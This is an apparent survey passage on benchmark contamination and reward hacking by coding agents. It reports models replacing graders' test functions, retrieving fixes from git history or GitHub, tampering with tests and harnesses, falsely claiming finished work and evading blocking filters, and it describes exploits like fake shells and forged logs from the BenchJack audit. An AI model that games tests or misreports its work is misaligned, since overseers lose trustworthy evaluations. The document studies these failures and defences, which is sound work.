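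OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the reference patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

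The company published examples but no rates, so the probe doesn't show how many fixes each model remembered. A model may also fail to recall during an ordinary run what 15 rounds of questioning can extract. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence that models recall fixes during a run, because GPT-5.2 used its memory while solving the task.

The second objection to the benchmark concerned its tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One pylint task fails any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics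 library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 tasks.

The two findings undermine the ranking of the best models. A model that has seen the fix in training can supply a name that the issue leaves out, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it will fail. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

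### When a pass is evidence of exposure

OpenAI's reasoning implies that passing a test of an unstated detail is itself evidence of exposure. How strong this evidence is depends on how easily a model without exposure could pass:

odds of exposure after a pass = odds before × P(pass if exposed) / P(pass if not exposed)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model was exposed to the answer, and an exposed model passes 90% of the time. If an unexposed model has a 1% chance of guessing the detail being tested, a pass raises the probability of exposure to about 99%. If the project's conventions raise the chance of guessing correctly to 60%, a pass raises the probability of exposure only to 60%.

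Some checks in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory across sessions, require a random string from an earlier session, which an agent cannot work out from the code. The name `get_annotation` is much easier to guess. The test that imports it also imports `get_visibility` from the same module, so a programmer who follows the project's naming habits has a fair chance of choosing the same name. OpenAI concedes that some models might choose it too.

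Luck is a poor explanation for a large number of such passes. If the 31 tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, and a model with no prior exposure to them had a 5% chance of passing each of the 82, it would pass about four. Conventions could raise that chance on many tasks at once, so the actual chance needs to be measured.

One way to test whether a missing detail can be guessed is to give the task to someone who has never seen the fix. Dan and colleagues did something similar when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, worked from the revised instruction, and they added the revision to the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Doing the same with the unrevised instruction would show how often a stranger guesses the missing detail. In a task from the security scanner vuls, two agents followed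 the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ending, which neither agent had guessed.

Even strong evidence of exposure does not show that a developer trained on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 could have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, which are public and familiar to many Django programmers. Its knowledge is still contamination, because the task asks for a change that Django had not yet made.

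### Clues in the issue and the repository

Some issues contain their own solution. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that had passed all their tests, written by an agent running GPT-4. For 82 of these (32.67%), the issue or its comments outlined the solution, and one SymPy issue included the exact code. The count covers solutions that were available to the model, whether or not it copied them. The share was also about a third among the agent's successes on SWE-bench Verified. The screening for clear wording would not have removed such issues, because including the fix makes a bug report clearer.

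SWE-Bench Pro replaced the original issues with instructions written by people, but some of those also revealed too much. Dan and colleagues counted 22 tasks whose main fault was a leaked solution. One instruction for the email program Tutanota specified the function and the block of code inside it to update. The repaired version describes only how errors should behave. Reviewers often disagree about where a helpful description becomes a leak. Engineers rejected an automated warning on 45 tasks, 26 of which had a warning about leaked solutions.

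An agent can also predict the tests from the project. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes systems that use the issue to write a test that reproduces the bug. One first retrieves a related test file from the repository as a guide. The instructions may also hint at how the work is graded. In its runs, Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a sound redesign that renames a method would fail the hidden ones.

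Some agents reason about the grader. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's monitor found "evaluator-aware patching" in 8.78% of the training attempts analysed. Those attempts passed 56.39% of the time, slightly less often than average. Guessing therefore brought no visible advantage, but agents may guess more on hard tasks, which would hide any benefit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model reasoned about graders at significant rates, sometimes without putting this reasoning into words. People reading transcripts will therefore miss some of it. The model's awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

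### When a guess replaces the task

Suppose an agent working on the days-in-a-month function expects hidden tests for February 1900 and February 2000, because century years often expose mistakes. If it responds by writing the full leap-year rule, the guess has improved the code, which will also work for 2100. If it stores the right answers for those two years and ignores the rule, it hasn't done the task. Both versions pass the expected tests, so only inputs the agent didn't expect can distinguish them. The IOI's 2021 rule on learning the test data used the same criterion.

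Guessing a function's name is harder to judge. An agent could define one function under five likely names so that one matches the name used in the hidden test. All five would work on any input, but the extra names would only help pass the test and would clutter the project. It is better to state the required name in the instruction, so that agents have no reason to guess.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

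In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but the recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had produced a complete reference patch word for word.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter selected 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents with access to each repository then looked for details that were missing from the prompt and couldn't be inferred from nearby code. A researcher made the final judgement and counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4%). A parallel review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%).

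Unlike the 59.4% from February, these are shares of the whole public set. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed over. Dan and colleagues repaired or retired many more tasks, but the main fault was in the grading software or the container for 247 of their 480 tasks, and in unstated requirements for 141.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete work. On others, a model could pass by guessing a missing detail, remembering it or finding it during the run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models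 copied fixes from the repositories' histories.

### How long the remedies last

Tasks newer than the training data give the clearest protection, but only until developers train on later data. The September 2025 tasks from SWE-rebench were new to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in November 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them. A fresh set therefore stays useful for about one generation of models, and scores from different sets are hard to compare because the difficulty changes too. Aleithan and colleagues saw GPT-4's success rate fall from 3.97% to 0.55% on newer issues, but these were different issues from those in the original set, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

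Private repositories can remain usable as tests for years if their owners keep them private. But testing a model through its developer's servers sends the issue and much of the code to that developer. The owner can keep the hidden tests and the reference patch elsewhere, but a successful run still produces a working solution on the developer's servers. *TensorBench* (2026) warns that task descriptions, transcripts and successful patches can all enter later training data. A contract can forbid this use. OpenAI also recommends passwords and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find and remove benchmark files. The strings work only if developers filter their data carefully.

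If a benchmark's builders plant a synthetic bug in public code, a model that remembers the original code can restore it. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole programs from specifications based on public repositories, and measured how much of each result consisted of 12-token sequences from the original code. For Claude Fable 5, the share exceeded half on 30 tasks and reached 98.38% on one. Eight other models never exceeded half. Synthetic bugs in well-known code may therefore fail to test one model from the first day but still work for another. Planting them in private code avoids the problem as long as the code stays private.

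Rephrasing an issue does little to stop a model from remembering the fix, as the disguise experiment showed, because the names in the repository still identify the project. Adding a missing requirement permanently removes any advantage on that detail from having seen the task before, but a model can still remember the rest of the patch. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired set. Most of the failures that remained before the repair had evidently come from faulty tasks, but because the tasks are public, it is impossible to tell from the score how many of the fixes the model already knew.

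Disguising the repository may stay effective longer than rephrasing, because each run can use new names and leave no fixed text to memorize. However, it is expensive, because GPT-5.4-mini read more than three times as many tokens in the disguised repositories. A stronger model might also recognize Django despite the new names.

Evaluators who keep using an old benchmark can try to remove memorized tasks from the score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens three SWE-bench collections for signs of memorization and excludes the tasks it flags. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes a model that compares each patch with the reference patch. This model checks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A patch that uses a memorized idea but implements it in different code would pass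 this screen.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers across separate sessions, on the theory that identical patches come from memory because reasoning would produce varied ones. But when a bug has one obvious one-line fix, a model that has never seen the bug will also write the same patch every time.

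## Reinforcement learning runs that taught agents to seek or replace the tests, late 2025–2026

A leak inflates the score in an evaluation, and in reinforcement learning it also changes the model, because the update reinforces the search that led to the answer. A controlled experiment from December 2025 shows how quickly this can make a rare, accidental behavior routine.

### A model that learned to replace its grader

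The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. The model had no tools and wrote each solution in a single reply. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which held the problem's tests. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, the new definition replaced the grader's. The prompt mentioned the function's name in passing but not that the model could replace the function.

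An answer counted as a reward hack if it passed only the model's own version of the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Each update used 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four updates. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If a hack is the only one to pass, the weighting rule explained earlier gives it a weight of about +3.9. This makes hacks slightly more likely in the next batch, and each one that passes makes them more likely again.

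The model began to hack regularly after 80 to 100 of the 200 updates. By the end, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the test function anyway. In some runs, these correct answers then became rarer. A fake test function earns full reward whether or not the program works, so solving the problem no longer increased the model's reward. A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

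The researchers also considered whether the model had misunderstood what the function was for. They repeated the training once with a prompt that explained more about how the function should work. The hack rate was lower, at about 21%, but the model still learned to hack.

### Penalising hacks or discarding them

The researchers tried two remedies for answers that a monitor flags as hacks. A penalty lowers the flagged answer's reward, while screening leaves the answer out of the training update. They first used a perfect monitor, which checked every answer against the real tests. The penalty kept the hack rate at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these remedies also solved more problems than the copy trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

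Screening was slightly worse because it removed only full hacks. Correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data, and replacing the function became more common.

A developer rarely has a perfect monitor, so the researchers tested weaker ones:

- They made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time. With the penalty, the average hack rate was 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack.
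- They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but the penalty still held the hack rate at 0%. One screening run learned to hack.
- They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. It was right about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, while two of three screening runs learned to hack. Both models learned noticeably less about solving problems.

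The run that failed with the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. A passing answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty took away the 3 points. Since the monitor missed 10% of hacks, a hack earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so when the model could not solve a problem, it still earned more on average by hacking. With a penalty of 4 points, the average reward for a hack falls to −0.1. To make hacking earn less than an honest wrong answer, the penalty has to exceed 3 points divided by the share of hacks the monitor catches. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest work that the monitor flags by mistake.

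The monitors may also have become less reliable because the model adapted to them. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge did badly. In another, the hacks the monitor missed contained more comments than those it caught, and some of the comments were misleading. There were too few such runs to show that the model had learned to evade the monitor.

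A third remedy, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. Researchers tell the model in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable, hoping it will link the behaviour to that instruction and not hack without it. When they removed the instruction, models from some runs had low hack rates, while models from others had learned the hack almost completely.

### Why EleutherAI saw less hacking

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI expected reinforcement learning to produce hacking easily and found that it did not. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable grader. A secure grader checked the same answers. The problem descriptions contained hints about the exploits, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

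The group mainly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, trying single and repeated attempts and varying the mix of exploits and the training settings. In an example run, the gap between the two graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of the gap came from faulty programs that contained no exploit, which a vulnerable grader accepted because its tests were weak. The models picked up hacking faster only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits, a setup the group considered too unlike ordinary training.

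EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen fell below 5%. The group concluded that the tendency to hack generalizes to new problems more readily in some model families than in others.

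The December experiment also used a Qwen 3 model, so the model family cannot explain the whole difference between the two projects. The tasks probably matter too. In the December experiment, one trick worked on every problem, so a success on one made hacking more likely to earn reward on all the others. The other project had 26 types of exploit, so a trick that worked against one grader often failed against the next. Repository tasks resemble those in the December experiment because the same few commands can retrieve fixes for thousands of bugs.

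### Blocking calls during training

The Qwen team ran into this problem while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model released in February 2026. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team had removed each repository's branches, tags and remotes (stored links to the server it came from). These standard protections seemed to be enough at first, but later in training, agents began to restore the GitHub link with `git remote add`, or to download the repository again with `git clone` or `curl`. The team attributes the change to the model's growing ability.

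Turning off the network would have stopped this, but the agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a repository, such as a GitHub address, and a keyword for network access, such as "git", "curl" or "wget". It then sent the agent a message explaining which action was prohibited.

The Qwen team read transcripts by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking, but the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* doesn't give hack rates from before and after the rule was added. With the rule in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer problems.

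The rule looks for specific text, so it can miss a download command that doesn't contain that text. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that installed a newer version of pytest to read pytest's source code, using an ordinary package command with no link to a repository. The rule can also stop an agent that only wants a project's installation instructions.

In June 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI described similar behaviour in its model GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. It also chained commands to find the hidden test cases and feed them to a script that produced the solution. GLM-5.2 tried such things more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

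Zhipu AI's filter has two stages. A set of rules picks out suspicious tool calls, and a language model then judges what each call is for. The judge should let through some of the harmless calls that a keyword rule would block. If it decides that a call is cheating, the system blocks the call and returns a dummy response. Zhipu AI lets the agent continue the task because aborted attempts could destabilize training. The Decoder gives no figures for how often the filter acted or what it missed.

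Qwen's message also reveals that a rule exists, so the agent can obey it or reword the command. A dummy response reveals less about the filter, but the agent may believe the false result and build its patch on it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two systems.

### Seven behaviours and a monitor that changes

By June 2026, the Qwen team had moved from a fixed blocking rule to monitoring whole attempts. *The Verification Horizon* sorts suspicious behaviour into seven types and reports how often each occurred in attempts at the training tasks. The team had already removed later commits and turned off the network where a task did not need it. On average, 59.99% of attempts passed.

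| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the fix itself, such as the changes in a pull request | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| External fix lookup | Searches online for the issue, the fix or a package that contains it | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the local history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
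| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses code by reasoning about the grader or hidden tests | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code for the particular inputs or names in visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes tests or their expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes test settings, package versions or the choice of tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |

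Only the first two types had above-average pass rates, and both involve looking for the fix outside the repository. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its cleanup had removed much of the advantage the other types gave. Another possible reason is that agents turn to tampering when they are already failing, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with special-casing.

The categories describe behaviour that could be hacking, and some cases are mild. In one example of test-oracle tampering, an agent noted an instruction not to change the tests, so it put a script to reproduce the bug in a new file in Django's test directory. This could affect the grade only if the file stayed there and the grader ran it.

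During training, the monitor checks the log of each attempt, including its commands, network use, file edits and final patch, against a list of patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When it finds one, it penalizes individual tokens, which can lower the reward for the shortcut without treating every step alike. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If the reviewer keeps finding a new shortcut, the team adds it to the list.

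The team compared models trained with and without this monitor on three benchmarks. In the table, a clean pass is one the monitor did not flag, and the last column adds clean and flagged passes together.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Flagged passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
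| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have picked the unmonitored one. The average clean pass rate was 60.53% with the monitor and 40.22% without it. This difference overstates the gain in ability, because the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of its flagged tasks without the shortcut. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training while the ordinary score stayed high.

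The figures also depend on the monitor's judgement, because a shortcut that neither the monitor nor the reviewer recognized would count as a clean pass. Updating the list makes this less likely, which is the main advantage over a fixed rule, but only a check not used in training could show how many shortcuts remain.

### Telling debugging from answer retrieval

Penalizing an agent for searching the git history requires a way to recognize innocent searches. Kim and colleagues wrote detailed rules for this when they reviewed FrogNano's evaluation runs in September 2026. Automatic searches first flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, mostly because the agent had used git or edited tests. Language-model judges then read the flagged attempts, and 31 (5.7%) turned out to be reward hacking. If a developer had penalized every flagged attempt in training, about 94% of the penalties would have fallen on acceptable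 work. The same work also gives rates of 2.5% and 3.07% for confirmed hacking attempts, so the exact rate is uncertain.

A commit in the git history counts as a leak only if it was made after the task's starting point, concerns the same issue and influences the submitted patch. Programmers often look up older commits to find out when a bug appeared, and the rules allow this even when the old code resembles the reference patch.

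The best evidence is the commit's date. A commit is also older if it appears in the ordinary history listing, without a request for all branches. Issue numbers are less reliable because a project may use two numbering systems. Django's tasks in SWE-bench carry GitHub pull request numbers such as 14311, while its commit messages cite tickets from another system with numbers such as 32314, so the larger number may belong to the older change.

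In the Django attempt that Kim and colleagues confirmed as an effective hack, the agent first found an older commit that had changed how sorting affects grouped queries, which was ordinary debugging. Later it asked GitHub for the files changed in the pull request that fixed the bug, and the reply contained the reference patch and the hidden test. The agent submitted the same change and also tried to run the hidden test by name.

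A correct fix can require an agent to edit a test. In one SymPy task, the fix makes a function return a value where it used to raise an error, so the agent has to update the old test to expect the value. Under the rules, an edit weakens a test only if it makes the test ineffective or accepts behaviour that the reference patch would not produce.

Kim and colleagues also separate whether a hack was present from whether it could have affected the score. Most confirmed hacks weakened a test that the grader later overwrote, so they did not raise the score. These hacks still count as attempts, because a developer wants to know whether the model keeps trying.

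### Edits to the harness itself

Tests can also leak through the harness, the program that runs the agent. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model while a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the harness to help it. The second model could change the prompt, the tools and the loop that runs each attempt, so it could also have put the hidden tests into the agent's prompt. The function that does this was switched off in the original harness, and an automatic gate checked every edit for attempts to restore it.

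In the main training run, the researchers read the code of the five new harnesses that joined the pool and found no access to hidden tests. In a separate search that did not train the coding model, the gate rejected all six proposed edits because each was an attempt to restore access, so the search produced no new harness.

The experiment did not train the model that made the six edits, so its reinforcement learning did not teach that model to seek the tests. The model was searching for harness changes that would raise the agent's results, and showing the agent the tests is an effective way to do that. Chen and colleagues point out that six rejections do not measure how often such edits occur, and that their code inspection could have missed other channels.

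In an earlier pilot from the same project, the researchers trained a smaller model with a reward that combined tests with a judge's opinion. Within 10 updates, the share of attempts in which the model falsely presented its work as complete rose from 31% to 78%. Chen and colleagues used this result to justify relying on tests instead of a judge's opinion.

### What each response teaches the model

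Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the days-in-a-month function. One solves it honestly, one passes by downloading the published fix, and six fail. The table shows how the responses differ in this case, using the earlier weighting rule, in which a positive weight reinforces an attempt.

| Developer's response | Attempt that sought the fix | Honest pass | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
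| No response | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Fix sealed off or call blocked, attempt then fails | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Fix sealed off or call blocked, attempt then passes honestly | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Hack detected, reward set to 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Hack detected, reward set to −1 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| Attempt discarded | None | +2.45 | −0.41 |

Sealing the environment keeps a hack from earning reward, but it doesn't teach the model to stop looking for one. If the agent searches for the fix, finds nothing and then solves the task, the update reinforces the search along with the solution. This fits what happened with FrogNano, where the grader overwrote edited tests throughout training, so weakening them never increased the reward. Over five rounds, confirmed hacking attempts stayed at about 2–3% while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

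Sealing also works only on leaks the developer knows about. To find others, *MiMo-V2.6* uses a dedicated "hack agent" that checks the known routes to the answer in each prepared environment and searches for new ones.

Blocking a call has much the same effect on the weights and lets the agent keep using the network for other things, but it depends on a filter that recognizes the call. If the filter misses one wording in a hundred, only that wording earns a reward, and training will favour it. A developer could reduce both problems by also penalising the text of each blocked call. The published descriptions of Qwen's rule and Zhipu AI's filter don't mention such a penalty.

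If a detected hack gets a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure, then trying a hack on a task the model is likely to fail cannot lower the reward and sometimes raises it. This happened in the December run, where the penalty was too small. Giving detected hacks a lower reward than honest failures discourages hacking directly, and is the strongest response when detection is accurate. With inaccurate detection it is the most harmful response, because it also teaches the model to avoid ordinary debugging that looks suspicious.

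Discarding an attempt avoids punishing honest work by mistake, but it teaches the model nothing about the hack. Related habits can survive in the remaining attempts, as happened in the December experiment. In an evaluation, discarding also changes the score. An agent with 50 honest passes, 10 hacks and 40 failures scores 50% if the hacks count as failures, but almost 56% if the evaluator discards them. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes the training of specialized coding agents, therefore gives confirmed answer retrieval a score of zero and keeps it in the total. It discards an attempt only when the repository cleanup failed, because the agent didn't cause that failure.

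A sensible approach is to close whatever routes to the tests the developer can, penalise clear use of those that remain, and keep a separate check outside training. The December experiment gives the cleanest evidence that a penalty can produce the intended behaviour, but it had only one loophole and a perfect record of its use. The best evidence from realistic tasks is the Qwen team's rising clean pass rate. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the opposite outcome, attempting to use the network after its developers closed the local route.

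A developer can check whether a model has stopped looking for answers by reopening a leak after training and removing the filter. Two outside tests come close to this. In one, Gupta and colleagues compared SWE-Bench Pro containers, and Qwen3-Coder-Next gained the most from the leaked history. Its developers had tried to keep later commits out of reach during training, so the model had little practice at leaving an open leak alone. The released model also combines several separately trained models, so the habit of looking for answers may have come from another part of its training.

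*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves the tests and a solution in a directory that the agent can open. With the first of its four types of prompt, GLM-5.2 hacked in 22 of 88 runs (25.0%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 14 of 88 (15.9%). The benchmark did not test a version of GLM-5.2 trained without the filter, so the filter may still have lowered the rate. With the fourth type, which told the agent not to read the directory's contents, GPT-5.6 Sol did not hack in any run and GLM-5.2 hacked in 4 of 88. In one of those four, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, and it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

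## Moving the grader out of the agent's container, 2026

In out-of-band grading, the harness takes only the agent's patch when the agent stops and grades it somewhere the agent never had access to. This can protect the score without a monitor that recognizes the hack, which penalties and filters need. Mareš had recommended in 2021 that contest organizers do something similar, but many agent benchmarks still graded work in a container the agent had controlled.

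Suppose an agent has finished the days-in-a-month function in such a container. The harness copies in the hidden tests, opens a shell, starts Python and pytest, and reads the log or a file containing the score. The agent may already have replaced one of these programs, or left a process running that rewrites the score file. Keeping the tests secret until grading does not prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to know what they check.

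### Tampering and leakage as separate failures

In *RewardHackingAgents*, published in March 2026, Atinafu and Cohen gave agents two ways to cheat and defended against each separately. The agents had to improve programs that learn to classify credit risks, photographs or the sentiment of sentences. Each working directory held a training script, an evaluation script, and data that included the final test examples. An agent could rewrite the evaluation script to report a better score, or have the training script read the test examples.

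To protect the score, the researchers computed it with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the directory. They also blocked the training script from opening the test examples. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 runs per setting with each of two language models.

| Defence | Runs in which a rewritten evaluation changed the score | Runs in which training read the test examples |
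|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean evaluation code | 0% | 100% |
| Test examples blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

These percentages show that each defence stops only one kind of cheating. An agent that has already read the answers can still use them after the grader is moved out of the container, and an agent that can edit the grader can cheat even if the answers are hidden. The percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat, because a fixed script tends to succeed every time or never.

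The researchers also ran agents whose prompt asked only for a better score. These agents tampered with the evaluation in 50% of runs and never read the test examples during training. The clean evaluation code kept any of the tampering from affecting the score. The models were TinyLlama and a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, both far weaker than current coding agents. The tampering rate was exactly 50% for both models, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never.

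Protecting the evaluation lengthened the median run by roughly 25–31%, partly because active agents triggered more evaluations. In runs where the agent changed nothing, using both defences added about 2%. The logging could miss a file that the training script opened through another program, so the finding of no leakage is less certain than the tampering rate.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues presented BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, writes an exploit, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation, and it may not change the benchmark beforehand.

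The search covers eight classes of flaw, which the researchers derived from earlier incidents.

| Flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SkillsBench graded in a container where the agent had administrator rights |
| Answers within the agent's reach | NetArena published 5,000 questions together with their answers |
| Grader executes the agent's text | AgentBench ran some answers as Python code |
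| Agent can instruct a judge model | WebArena did not mark where the agent's answer began and ended in the judge's prompt |
| Loose text matching | One WebArena answer listing every number from 0 to 999 matched many correct answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench did not count a run as failed when the scoring code crashed |
| Reliance on output the agent can forge | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could write in advance |
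| Unnecessary permissions | An AgentBench container could control other containers on the host machine |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark. Relatively few came from shared environments, but one such flaw often exposed every task.

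On Terminal-Bench, for example, the exploit replaced the program that the grader later used to download its test software. The grader then installed a fake test runner, which reported success. The agent could do this because it worked in the container before the grader ran there.

Grading in a fresh container would fix Terminal-Bench's problem but not SWE-bench's, because SWE-bench's grader already receives only a patch, and that patch can include the pytest configuration file described earlier.

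BenchJack could read the graders' code, which most agents can't do. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three models to hack 1,860 terminal tasks without showing them the graders. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both audits were searches for exploits, so neither measures how often models cheat in ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of BenchJack's exploits might be hard for a model to construct.

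### Why most repairs failed

The researchers then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and list of flaws as a guide. The repairs blocked almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the repaired versions, and the share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The table shows six of the ten benchmarks.

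| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before repair | Tasks hacked after one repair | What the new exploit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A score file written before grading |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | A replaced shell |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Ordinary code in the patch that forged the log |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Configuration files in subdirectories and a replaced Python program |
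| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 100% | 8% | A rule for impossible tasks |
| WebArena (website tasks) | 100% | 6% | Loose text matching |

The repair to Terminal-Bench had the grader print a random secret string before and after the test output and ignore everything outside the two strings. The new exploit replaced the shell with a fake one that printed the secret strings normally but, instead of running the tests, printed a false pass between them.

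On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired grader rejected any patch that touched any file on a list of configuration files. The new exploit put its code in an ordinary package file, which Python loads when a test imports the package. The code printed passing results in the correct format and ended the process before the real tests ran.

SWE-Bench Pro's repair changed more of the design. It turned off the network, made the grader's working directory read-only, and interpreted the test log on the host machine, outside the container. The grader also rejected a run if any expected test failed or the test command ended with an error. The new exploits didn't work on any of the 465 non-Python tasks, but they still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%). Submitted code could no longer tamper with the program that interpreted the log, but it could still write the log.

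Wang and colleagues kept attacking and repairing the four benchmarks that had improved most. After three rounds, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. A better attacker might still hack more. The researchers conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader read its data from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's.

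### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 grades a patch

In May 2026, Harbor (2026), the framework CAIS had used for its SWE-Bench Pro evaluations, added an option to grade in a separate container. With this option, Harbor copies over only the files that a task's builders name. Dan and colleagues used Harbor for SWE-Bench Pro V2, which they released in October with a more detailed procedure for grading patches.

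Before running the agent, the researchers removed later commits from every image so that the agent could not find the fix in the repository's history. They had also repaired 40 images, some of which contained leaked test files or fixtures, the stored data that tests read.

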